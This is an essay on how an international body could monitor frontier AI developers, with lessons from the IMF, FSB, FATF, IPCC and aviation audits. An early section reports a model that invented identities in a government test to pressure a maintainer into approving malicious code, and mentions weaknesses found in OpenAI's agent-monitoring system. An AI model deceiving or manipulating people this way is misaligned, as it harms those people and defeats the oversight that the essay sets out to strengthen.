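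Incident reports are harder to interpret. A developer that reports two incidents in a year may be safer than one that reports forty, or it may not be looking for them. A body would need a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting it and a way to find unreported ones. Developers do disclose some serious cases. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to the site's story on Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models invented identities during a British government test to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The body would learn more from such cases if it could read the logs. After a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR briefly investigated how the AI agents had behaved and reasoned.

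Internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff, is the easiest of these for outsiders to overlook. A company can use a model for months before the public hears of it, and some models are never released. A monitoring body should first ask for the date on which most employees got access to a new model, which a developer can report with almost no effort. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, this was among the most useful dates in METR's later study of Anthropic, because it put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

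It should then ask how the developer monitors those models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. Any right to inspect should therefore include a right to return and check such fixes.

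### Negotiated access at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The results are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), which quotes the report, the material also included forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

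The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

All of this depended on Anthropic's consent. The company could decline individual requests, and Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion.

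Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow it down. METR listed these gaps in a table and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

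The access was still useful because METR could read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report as well as the public one. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said that they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which would have been hard to work out from the public report.

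An earlier exercise had less trouble with redactions. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for signs that AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. This is probably because METR was looking for evidence of misbehaviour, which can embarrass a company, rather than evidence about what speeds up its research, which can help a competitor.

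A monitoring body needs access as deep as METR had at Anthropic, backed by a legal right. METR learned a great deal without any legal power over the company, whereas the German supervisor in the Herstatt case had legal power but never sent its own staff to inspect the trading books. The legal right matters partly because an invited evaluator has to consider whether it will be invited back. Bot Mutiny reports that METR said its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one team member, who declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not need to worry about being invited back, but companies would presumably still offer inspectors jobs.

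Staffing need not be an obstacle. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 28 person-weeks. Doing the same at ten developers once a year would take about 280 person-weeks, or roughly six full-time staff. That covers only one question. A body that also tested models and investigated incidents would need several times as many people, but it would still be tiny compared with the IAEA's inspectorate.

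### Trade secrets and national security

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument is better than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets because, if fast progress is part of the danger, publishing ways to speed it up would increase the danger.

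But the same argument can be used to justify removing evidence that would merely look bad, and outsiders cannot tell which kind a company has removed. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get a report at all, and suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest. Congress could reasonably do that, but an international body has no subpoena power, so its founders have to agree on the terms of secrecy in advance.

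Under the Additional Protocol to nuclear safeguards agreements, a state can ask for "managed access", which lets it cover equipment or switch off screens to protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer the question they came to settle. Under the ordinary safeguards agreements, a state can also have inspectors examine its most sensitive plant designs on its own premises, without sending copies to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. Anthropic made a similar arrangement in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees workspace and company equipment inside its offices but kept the power to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

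National security is the harder problem, because governments fear the inspectors as well as the readers of the report, and they have some reason to. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government, and the UN replaced that inspection team within a year. Chinese and American officials would each expect the other country's inspectors to spy in their laboratories. States can reject individual IAEA inspectors, which reduces this fear, but Iran used that right in 2023 to exclude several of the most experienced ones.

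Hatz describes research on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that the more complex the technology was, the more trust the two sides needed, because each risked exposing sensitive information. Frontier AI is among the most complex technologies, so a body with rival states as members should start by collecting facts that reveal little about how a model works, such as chip totals, dates of internal deployment and whether a model passed an agreed test. A small group of inspectors accepted by the host government could examine technical details on site, but not take them away.

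Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason to keep some material private, which is that malicious actors could use it. A full account of how a model helped testers design a weapon would be dangerous for anyone to hold, including the international body if its computers were insecure. Governments need to know that the test took place and how the model did, but nobody needs to publish the full account.

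Companies should be able to propose redactions, because they know best what a competitor could use, but they should not make the final decision. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, it saw the full text and judged the company's redactions against four criteria. A monitoring body could do the same routinely and send disputes to an arbitrator with security clearance. It could also publish evidence withheld as a commercial secret after, say, eighteen months. Methods age quickly in this field, so the developer would lose little.

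The body cannot wait that long to publish its conclusions, since the developer may have replaced the model several times by then. The founding instrument should let the body publish them at once, without anyone's permission, along with a list of what it was not allowed to disclose.

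## Assessing the risk and publishing the findings

A body that gets good information can still fail to warn of a crisis. Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, the governments of the largest economies usually gave IMF economists the information they asked for. Yet the IMF's main message was optimistic as late as April 2007.

### How the IMF missed the crisis

The fullest account of this failure is the Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). The Office is part of the IMF but reports to its Executive Board instead of its management. Its team read internal and published documents, mainly from 2004 to 2007, and interviewed government officials, Board members, current and former staff, and people at banks and other international organisations. The team asked whether staff had noticed the weaknesses that made the financial system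 fragile and what they had told governments about them, rather than whether the IMF had predicted the crisis, which it had not.

At the IMF, an analyst decides what the figures mean, then other departments comment on the draft, managers settle the main message, and the government concerned may argue about the wording. The team found problems at every stage.

The analysts were a close-knit group of macroeconomists. They believed that markets would discipline banks and that crises were unlikely in rich countries, and they worried mostly about trade imbalances and a sudden fall in the dollar. The Independent Evaluation Office called this groupthink, in which a cohesive group argues within shared assumptions but never tests them. After the Asian crisis, the IMF began regularly rating countries' vulnerability, but it left out advanced economies, although some Board members wanted to include them.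 In 2009 staff built a version for advanced economies and tried it on data available in 2006. It rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risks for 2007. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because its designers already knew which countries had got into trouble. It still suggests that the IMF missed a chance to notice the danger by leaving these economies out.

Some IMF economists saw parts of the danger and described them in the *Global Financial Stability Report*, one of the IMF's two main publications at the time, but in general terms and without estimating the size of the problem. The warnings did not appear in the other publication, the *World Economic Outlook*, or in the IMF's reports on the countries with the largest financial centres. In one survey, almost half of the respondents in the departments that cover countries said they seldom or never used the *Stability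 Report*. Departments also commented on one another's drafts so late that the writers had usually made up their minds.

Staff were also reluctant to criticise large members, and felt freer to be blunt with smaller ones. Several senior people said that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", whereas nobody suffered for a conventional assessment that turned out to be wrong. American officials put no overt pressure on the economists who covered the United States, but officials in some other large advanced economies pressed for milder wording. One economist described the final meetings as "negotiation sessions on language". Governments occasionally asked the IMF to replace the head of a visiting team, and staff throughout the organisation knew about it.

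The Office concluded that analytical weaknesses were central to the failure and that political pressure was not a major factor, "with the possible exception of self-censorship". It acknowledged that this ranking was subjective, and the ranking may understate the influence of the large members. An economist who knows that criticising a powerful government is risky also has a reason to find that government's arguments convincing, so it is hard for anyone, including the economist, to tell afterwards whether self-censorship or weak analysis was responsible.

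### The IMF's reply

The IMF's management broadly endorsed the recommendations. According to IMF (2011), its head, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, noted that the organisation had already admitted failing to warn early or pointedly enough. IMF staff were more combative, objecting that "groupthink" describes the failure as much as it explains it. They added that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had missed the crisis too. The few people the Office praised for foreseeing it were macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities, so a more varied staff might not have done better.

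The two sides also disagreed about whether missing data was a core reason for the failure. The Office argued that it was not, since staff had estimated the financial sector's losses in April 2008 without any new access. Staff replied that they had lacked figures on individual banks and on risks that banks kept off their balance sheets, so they could not tell whether securitisation, the packaging of loans into tradable securities, was spreading risk or concentrating it. Many Executive Board members were also concerned about the lack of data, according to the IMF's *The Chairman's Summing Up* (2011).

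Both could be right. Better data might have shown staff how serious the problems were, but they ignored or misread figures they already had, which showed rapid growth in credit and borrowing. A body for frontier AI could make the same mistake even with complete test results if, for example, all its analysts assumed that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use.

Inviting comments from outside experts is a safeguard that takes little effort. In the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Independent Evaluation Office Report* (2011), Strauss-Kahn suggested letting such experts, including some known to disagree with the staff, comment from time to time on reports about the largest economies. A monitoring body could go further and publish an outside comment with every major finding.

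The Office also wanted the IMF to err more often on the side of warning about large economies. Staff feared that this would produce routine lists of risks and more false alarms, which governments would learn to ignore. Their concern was reasonable. Suppose a country has a crisis in 4 years out of 100, and a method warns of three of them but also gives a false warning in 10% of the 96 calm years. The government will then receive about thirteen warnings in a century, about ten of them false.

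It may still be right to act on all thirteen warnings. If preparing costs 1 billion dollars each time, and being prepared for a real crisis saves 20 billion, the government spends 13 billion and saves 60 billion across the three real crises. If preparing costs 10 billion each time, it loses money. A useful warning therefore has to estimate the damage as well as the probability, and the *Stability Report* left out the scale of the problem.

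### Warnings behind closed doors

In late 2008 the G20 finance ministers asked the IMF and the predecessor of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to develop an Early Warning Exercise. It covers tail risks, which are unlikely events that would do great damage. The IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023) explains that the IMF and FSB carry it out twice a year, and that the IMF tends to lead on the wider economy and the FSB on financial regulation. According to IMF (2010), the aim is to help prevent crises and limit their damage. The two organisations do not try to predict when a crisis will happen.

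Robinson (2014), in *The IMF Response to the Global Crisis*, a background paper for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, describes how the IMF-FSB Early Warning Exercise works. An IMF group from several departments collects possible topics from the IMF's own research and from outside sources, including academics and people in the markets. The IMF's second-in-command approves the final choice and presents the results at the spring and annual meetings. The head of the FSB's vulnerabilities committee gives a separate presentation. According to the Independent Evaluation Office's *Multilateral Surveillance* (2019), about 50 ministers and central bank governors attend. Only the lead speakers get papers in advance, and nobody takes formal minutes.

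In the IMF's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010), John Lipsky, then the IMF's second-in-command, gave two reasons for keeping the contents confidential: officials speak more candidly in private, and the public might confuse an unlikely scenario with the IMF's forecast. More generally, IMF staff have worried that publishing frank criticism could set off a bad reaction in the markets.

Secrecy limits the Exercise's reach and influence. Fewer than a third of IMF members have direct access to the presentations. Robinson found that many officials knew little about the discussion even when their own minister had attended, and very few could name a policy that it had changed. In April 2013 the IMF used the Exercise to warn a few dozen ministers and governors about the risks of ending unusually loose monetary policy. A month later, the US Federal Reserve hinted that it would buy fewer bonds, and markets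 fell sharply in many emerging economies. The Independent Evaluation Office found that the public *Stability Report* took up these risks only after the event, so investors and most governments had not received the IMF's warning in time.

The two presentations also differ in how they are reviewed, which matters to anyone designing a similar one. A small team prepares the IMF's without the usual review by other departments, and officials found it thought-provoking. The FSB circulates its own to the whole vulnerabilities committee, whose members can object. The FSB's presentation seems to prompt less discussion, partly because many in the audience already know the material. Review by members probably removes some mistakes, but it also removes surprising findings, which an early warning should include.

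Most of the arguments for secrecy do not apply to AI. A warning about a bank can start a run on it, but announcing that a model failed a test does not usually make the model more dangerous. If a finding would tell criminals which model to use for an attack, the monitoring body should give the developer a few weeks to fix the problem before publishing. It might also discuss speculative risks privately, provided that it publishes its conclusions once it has evidence.

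Even when everyone hears a warning, politicians still have a hard decision to make. At the Istanbul meetings in 2009, Jean-Pierre Landau of the French central bank said that leaders had to make a "social choice" between acting too early, which would reduce growth, and letting a bubble grow too large (GlobalCapital's *Early warnings will focus politicians minds officials hope*). Analysts can inform that choice by telling leaders how much harm each mistake would do.

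### What government approval buys

Governments must approve the summary of an IPCC report before the IPCC publishes it. They first agree on an outline and nominate scientists, and the IPCC's elected leadership chooses the authors from these nominees. Other experts review the first draft, then experts and governments both comment on the second. Editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and replies. Finally, delegates from the member governments meet the authors, usually for a week or more, and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. They accept the long chapters behind it without editing them.

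IPCC delegates can ask for different wording, but the authors are in the room and can refuse a sentence that their chapters do not support. The governments try to agree on every line, and once they have, they can no longer disown the result. Russia and Saudi Arabia joined the other governments in approving the IPCC's 2021 conclusion that human activity had unequivocally warmed the planet. This made it much harder for their negotiators to dispute the science, although they could still argue about what to do.

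Approval can also remove inconvenient material. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the IPCC's 2014 report, complained in an open letter about the approval meeting in Berlin. Governments approved the summary's section on his subject only after the authors had cut almost three quarters of the text, including nearly all the examples. The full chapter kept the material, but few ministers read the chapters.

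The process is also slow. Governments agreed the outline of the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change in September 2017 and approved its summary in August 2021, nearly four years later. Its 234 authors had to consider more than 78,000 review comments. They could cite only papers that journals had accepted by the end of January 2021, so even the newest evidence was six months old on publication. That delay hardly matters for sea level, but an AI developer may replace its best model in less than six months.

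This is a further reason to let the experts of a frontier AI body publish their technical findings without anyone's permission. Governments could still meet once a year to approve a short statement drawn from those findings. Their approval would commit them to the statement, but no government could suppress a finding by having it deleted from the statement. Giving governments control of the findings would also invite disputes like the existing one over the independence of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

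### Who pays the analysts

Publication rules will not protect analysts who depend on the governments or companies they assess. Many of the FSB's few dozen secretariat staff are on loan from member authorities. The BIS houses the secretariat and pays nearly all of the FSB's direct costs, which are about 15 million Swiss francs a year. The IMF, by comparison, has an administrative budget of roughly 1.5 billion dollars.

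Funding the FSB through the BIS is cheap and avoids an annual argument over contributions. But central banks own the BIS, and they are among the authorities that the FSB reviews. There is no well-known case of the BIS using its money to change a finding. Still, a body that had to criticise its main funder in public would be in a better position if the funder could not stop paying.

Compulsory contributions, which fund the IAEA's regular budget of more than 400 million euros, give governments the least control over how the money is used. A government can pay late, but it can't earmark its share for a project it likes. The IPCC relies on voluntary contributions, which give donors more control. When the United States, until then its largest contributor, stopped paying in 2017, other governments had to fill the gap.

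The IMF earns most of its own income, largely from lending, so it doesn't depend on any single donor. But in the calm years before 2007 few countries borrowed, the IMF's income fell, and in 2008 it cut its staff. The Independent Evaluation Office found that the downsizing distracted management and senior staff at a particularly important time. A monitoring body needs at least as much money in quiet years as in bad ones, because in quiet years it could still give an early warning.

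Officials on loan bring recent knowledge of how regulators work, and they make up most of the Basel Committee's secretariat. But like the experts on the FSB's review teams, they may hesitate to criticise an employer they will return to. The simplest rule is that nobody on loan works on findings about their own country. For frontier AI, the rule should cover developers too, and it should bar staff from joining a company for a year or two after they have assessed it.

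That restriction makes pay more important. Few people can test frontier models, and developers pay them very well. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but far below what a leading developer offers senior researchers. An international body on ordinary diplomatic pay scales would probably recruit people early in their careers and lose them once they became good at the work.

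Paying staff properly would not be very expensive by the standards of international organisations. Sixty technical staff at 400,000 dollars each, including overheads, would cost 24 million dollars a year, which is somewhat more than the FSB's direct costs and under 2% of the IMF's budget. If ten developers split this cost equally through a compulsory levy, each would pay 2.4 million dollars a year. Computing for the tests would add to the cost, perhaps substantially.

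### Pressure on the World Bank's rankings

Senior World Bank officials changed figures in its yearly *Doing Business* report, even though the Bank had plenty of money and qualified staff. The report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared about their rankings, and some paid the Bank for advice on reforms that would improve their scores.

In 2017, the draft of the World Bank's next Doing Business report ranked China 85th, down from 78th. The Bank was then asking its members, including China, for more capital. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank later hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had asked how the staff might improve China's score, and that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and one of her advisers had pressed the staff to find a way. The investigators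 found that the staff then changed some of the data for three indicators, and the published report ranked China 78th again. They also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in a later edition. Staff told the investigators they had feared retaliation if they objected.

The Bank ended *Doing Business* on the day it released the investigators' report. Georgieva, who by then headed the IMF, denied wrongdoing. The IMF's Executive Board examined the matter in October 2021, decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and kept her in the job.

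A single published rank attracts pressure because a small change in the data can visibly change the result. An AI body that ranked developers by safety would face the same pressure, from companies as well as governments. It would be safer to publish each test's results separately, with enough detail for an outsider to recalculate them. Anyone who negotiates with members over money should also not see the results before publication.

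### Whether formal independence is enough

The World Bank had rules against tampering with data. *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall, 2017) examines whether international organisations perform well because of rules like these. Lall compared roughly fifty organisations. He measured their performance using evaluations that donor governments had carried out when deciding where to spend aid, and he surveyed staff to find out how independent of governments each organisation was in practice.

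The organisations with more freedom in practice performed better, but formal rules that promised independence did not reliably produce it. Lall argues that organisations perform badly mainly because governments use them to pursue narrow national interests, rather than because officials ignore their instructions. He says organisations keep their freedom when they have lasting alliances with groups other than national governments, such as charities and other international bodies, and when their work is too technical for governments to direct in detail.

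The second condition is mildly encouraging for AI, since few foreign ministries have the expertise to tell engineers how to test a model. But the study compares organisations at one point in time, so some of the effect may run the other way, with governments leaving an organisation alone because it already works well. The sample also leans towards bodies that receive aid money, and running a vaccination programme is quite different from publishing a finding about a member's largest company. The result gives reason to doubt that a well-drafted independence clause will be enough, but it is weaker evidence about what would be.

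### Signs that someone has softened an assessment

Outsiders rarely see a body's first drafts, but they can compare the documents it publishes, and the most useful comparison is between the long report and the short one. Mühleisen (2026), in *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice*, made this comparison for the IMF's 2026 spring meetings. IMF staff had written in their report on the United States that its public debt was "a growing global stability risk". In their report on China, they had estimated that the currency might be undervalued by 12 to 21%. Neither finding appeared in the *World Economic Outlook* or in the opening speech by the IMF's head. Mühleisen, a former IMF official, accepts that these texts are about the world economy as a whole, but the two largest economies are a big part of it.

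Vague statements such as "risks remain elevated", which could be true in almost any year, are another warning sign. If a report describes a danger without giving its size, its probability or where it is building up, either the writers did not know or someone preferred not to tell. A reader can often find out which by checking how the same body writes about a small country in a similar position. If the language about the small country is much more precise, the omission was probably deliberate.

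Delays in publication can also be informative if the rules are public. Under the IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy*, staff may not negotiate their reports with the government concerned or, with some exceptions, show it drafts. After the Executive Board has considered a report, the government normally has seven days to request changes, and the IMF ignores requests that arrive after 28 days. If the government refuses publication, the IMF announces the refusal. A report that appears four weeks after the Board meeting may therefore have been disputed, though a slow ministry can cause the same delay. An AI body should copy these rules and also publish a list of every change a government or developer requested, noting whether it accepted each one.

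When a change of method lets a country or company keep its place in a ranking although the underlying facts have got worse, outsiders should ask for the result under the old method. Readers can also record when a body first mentions each danger. The Independent Evaluation Office did this for the *Stability Report* and found several risks from 2013 to 2015 that the report discussed at length only after they had materialised. Some of those delays were surely honest oversights, but chance would be a less likely explanation if the late warnings mostly concerned powerful members.

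None of these comparisons will reveal a criticism that an analyst decided not to write. Only the staff know about such omissions, and they may report in an anonymous survey what they would not tell a manager. Robinson reports that in the IMF's 2013 staff survey, fewer than 20% of the more junior staff answered favourably when asked whether employees could challenge the traditional way of doing things. Mühleisen proposes regularly asking staff in surveys whether their messages reach the Board and the public without substantial weakening. The founders of a new body could require such a survey every year and have someone other than its management publish the answers.

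## Getting findings acted on

Most monitoring bodies cannot force a government or a company to act on their findings, but they can increase the pressure to act. The table lists the usual ways they do this, from mildest to harshest.

| Means of pressure | Example | Cost of doing nothing | Who has to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | IMF consultations | Almost none | Nobody |
| Published comparison | FSB reports on its members' reforms | Embarrassment | Journalists, voters and other regulators |
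| Listing | FATF grey list | Lost investment, slower payments | Banks and investors |
| Loss of market access | Aviation safety ratings | Lost sales or routes abroad | Governments of large markets |
| Referral | IAEA reports to the UN Security Council | Sanctions | The Council, including its five permanent members |

Harsher ways of getting findings acted on need more help from outside the body, so a designer cannot simply choose the harshest. They can also reduce the information the body gets, because a government that expects to be punished for its answers may stop giving them.

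Private advice works best when the recipient accepts that there is a problem and wants to fix it quietly. A deadline also helps. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, reports flaws privately to the software's maker and normally allows 90 days for a fix before publishing the details. A finance minister who receives confidential advice from the IMF faces no such deadline. A body for frontier AI could easily adopt the 90-day limit, or a shorter one for dangerous faults.

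### Publication and the bank rules

Published criticism sometimes gets even a powerful government to act. In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by the British company BAE Systems. In 2008 the OECD's bribery group harshly criticised Britain for its outdated bribery law and warned that foreign business partners and development banks might need to check British companies more carefully. Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in 2010. The group was not solely responsible, since British lawyers and campaigners had wanted a new law for years, but its criticism gave them a good argument.

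The Financial Stability Board (FSB) depends more heavily on publication because its Charter creates no legal obligations. It publishes a yearly table showing which reforms each member has adopted, and it watches six priority areas more closely, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*. In 2025 South Africa, which then held the G20 presidency, asked for a review of how well this monitoring was working. Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair and former US bank regulator, led the review.

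His interim report, the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), came out that October and described "a worrisome slowdown in implementation". Members had mostly adopted the reforms agreed soon after the financial crisis of 2007–09, but their record on later ones was uneven. Rules for derivatives traded outside exchanges, which the G20 agreed in 2009, were in force in the jurisdictions with the vast majority of that trading, but only seven jurisdictions had introduced or adjusted tools for making money market funds safer by early 2024, more than two years after the FSB proposed them. Quarles suggested that memories of the crisis had spurred the early work and that the COVID-19 pandemic had later distracted regulators.

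The true record may be somewhat worse, because the review did no new checking and relied on earlier reports, some of which only repeated what governments said about themselves. For example, every member had reported by 2022 that it had a framework for overseeing risks to the whole financial system, but the review noted that its team had not looked into this further.

The biggest gap was in Basel III, the rules on capital and liquidity that the Basel Committee wrote after the crisis. The Committee published the first parts in 2010 and the last in 2017, which had a deadline of January 2023. Quarles's team expected nearly 20 years to pass between the start of work on Basel III and its full adoption. A simple count of countries understated the delay, because those that had not yet fully adopted the rules included the United States and the United Kingdom, which have some of the world's largest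 banks.

Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), announced in January 2025 that it would postpone its version by a year, to 1 January 2027. The PRA's *PS1/26* (2026) attributes the delay to uncertainty about when other major jurisdictions would adopt the standards, and to concern for competitiveness and growth. HM Treasury has confirmed that date for most of the rules. Regulation Tomorrow's *Draft SI the Capital Requirements Regulation (Market Risk Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* (2026) explains that banks using their own models to calculate the risk of trading losses have until January 2028 for that part of the rules, again because some other jurisdictions had not fixed their dates.

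American regulators proposed their version in July 2023, but it met a "significant backlash", according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). On 19 March 2026 they made a new proposal, which Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) calls "a second full attempt". They expect the new rules, together with changes to stress tests, to reduce capital requirements modestly. This reduction would not by itself breach the Basel standards, which set minimums that American rules partly exceed. On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026) says that final rules will take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, so the United States will be more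 than four years late.

Everyone concerned knew about these delays, but publishing them did not end them and may even have made waiting easier. Britain put off its rules because it could see that others were late, and a published comparison can show a reluctant government the same thing. Publication seems to work better when most members have already acted and the laggard stands out.

The second report of the review came out in October 2026. According to an FSB announcement reproduced in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI &amp; Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026), it examines how far the design of FSB policies helps members carry them out. The interim report contained a good example of the problem. The FSB's July 2025 recommendations on borrowing by non-banks let each country choose its own measures, and the FSB conceded that this would make it particularly hard to monitor whether anyone had followed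 them. The FSB allowed this freedom deliberately because markets and laws differ, and members might not have agreed without it. But a body that intends to rely on publication needs recommendations specific enough for others to see when a member hasn't carried them out.

Old gaps also persist. A 2011 FSB standard covers temporary public funding for failing banks while authorities restructure or close them. In 2026, a peer review found that members still had work to do on it, according to the FSB's *Reports to the G20*.

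### How the grey list works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes ratings that allow countries to be compared, and then lists countries with weak controls. In a mutual evaluation, assessors from other countries visit and examine the government's efforts against money laundering and terrorist financing. They grade the country's laws on each of the 40 recommendations. They also grade its results on eleven outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict launderers and courts confiscate their money. A country with excellent laws but no prosecutions therefore does badly on results.

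Poor ratings lead to a closer review. In the last full round of evaluations, a country could trigger this by scoring in the bottom half of the scale on 20 or more of the 40 recommendations. It normally had a year to improve. If it did not do enough, the FATF agreed an action plan with its government and put it on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. A country gets off the list by completing the plan and passing another visit. South Africa went on the list in February 2023 with 22 items to complete, and came off in October 2025. The FATF keeps a separate black list for countries such as North Korea, against which it asks governments to take counter-measures.

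Banks and investors penalise countries on the FATF's grey list, although the FATF does not ask anyone to. They ask more questions about payments, charge more or stay away, partly because their own regulators may blame them if something goes wrong. The EU also keeps a list, largely based on the FATF's, and requires its banks to check transactions with listed countries more thoroughly.

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that gray-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Gray-listed countries differ from others in many ways that also affect investment, such as political stability. To account for this, Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to choose, from many such factors, those that best predicted either listing or capital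 flows, and then controlled for them.

This is a very large effect, perhaps too large. The method can control only for things that somebody has measured, and a country may get listed just when its government is becoming less competent in ways that investors notice but that are not captured in statistics. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network that carries messages between banks. It found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent no fewer, with little sign of an effect on trade. The two results measure different things and could both be right. Together they make it fairly likely that listing hurts a country, but the size of the harm remains very uncertain.

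Listing a country also seems to change its laws. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) finds that listed countries passed laws against terrorist financing sooner than unlisted ones, and attributes this largely to pressure from banks and investors.

### Who pays for a listing

Poorer countries have several reasonable complaints about this system. They have to spend scarce money and skilled staff on rules designed for rich financial centres, although much of their own economy may run on cash. Foreign banks sometimes find it simplest to close accounts across a whole country, which hurts charities and families who receive money from relatives abroad, even though they had no part in writing the faulty law. Most countries that have been listed belong only to regional bodies, so they have little say in the FATF's decisions.

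In October 2024 the FATF partly accepted the point and decided to concentrate its reviews on its own members, other high-income countries and countries with financial sectors of more than 10 billion dollars. It would review the least developed countries only if they posed a significant risk, and would give them two years to improve instead of one. A body for frontier AI could apply the same idea from the start by evaluating only the countries that have frontier developers or very large data centres, since other countries have no use for the AI laws it would inspect and would gain nothing from the inspection.

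Evidence also suggests that the pressure falls on the wrong countries. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms in over 180 countries, asking them to set up companies with hidden owners. Firms in tax havens, which had been under international pressure for years, asked for proof of identity more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

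In 2016 the United States received the FATF's lowest possible grade for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, though its other results were good enough to keep it off the grey list. In January 2021 Congress enacted a law requiring companies to report their owners, and the FATF's criticism probably helped it to pass. The duty to report began only in January 2024, and in March 2025, weeks after a new administration took office, the Treasury exempted all domestic companies from it. So the poor grade had some influence on the FATF's most powerful member over several years, but banks were not going to stop dealing with the United States because of it.

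### Losing access to a market

Aviation regulators use a more direct threat. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country recognises another's certificates for aircraft and pilots if the other meets the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. For decades nobody checked this systematically. In 1992, after several accidents involving foreign airlines, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess the regulators of countries whose airlines flew to America. If a regulator falls short, its country's airlines may keep their existing flights to America but may not add any. ICAO's own audits, which cover all its members, became compulsory in 1999.

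Both programmes examine each country's regulator and leave it to supervise the airlines. This saves a great deal of work, since ICAO has 193 member states and there are thousands of airlines. It also gives airlines a reason to lobby their own government for better supervision, because a poor finding against the regulator hurts careful airlines as well as careless ones.

In Thailand's case, other governments trusted ICAO's finding enough to act on it, though ICAO itself had no power to ground airlines. ICAO's auditors found serious faults in Thailand's aviation regulator in 2015. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's rating that December. The Thai government set up a new regulator, which re-examined the country's airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017. The FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

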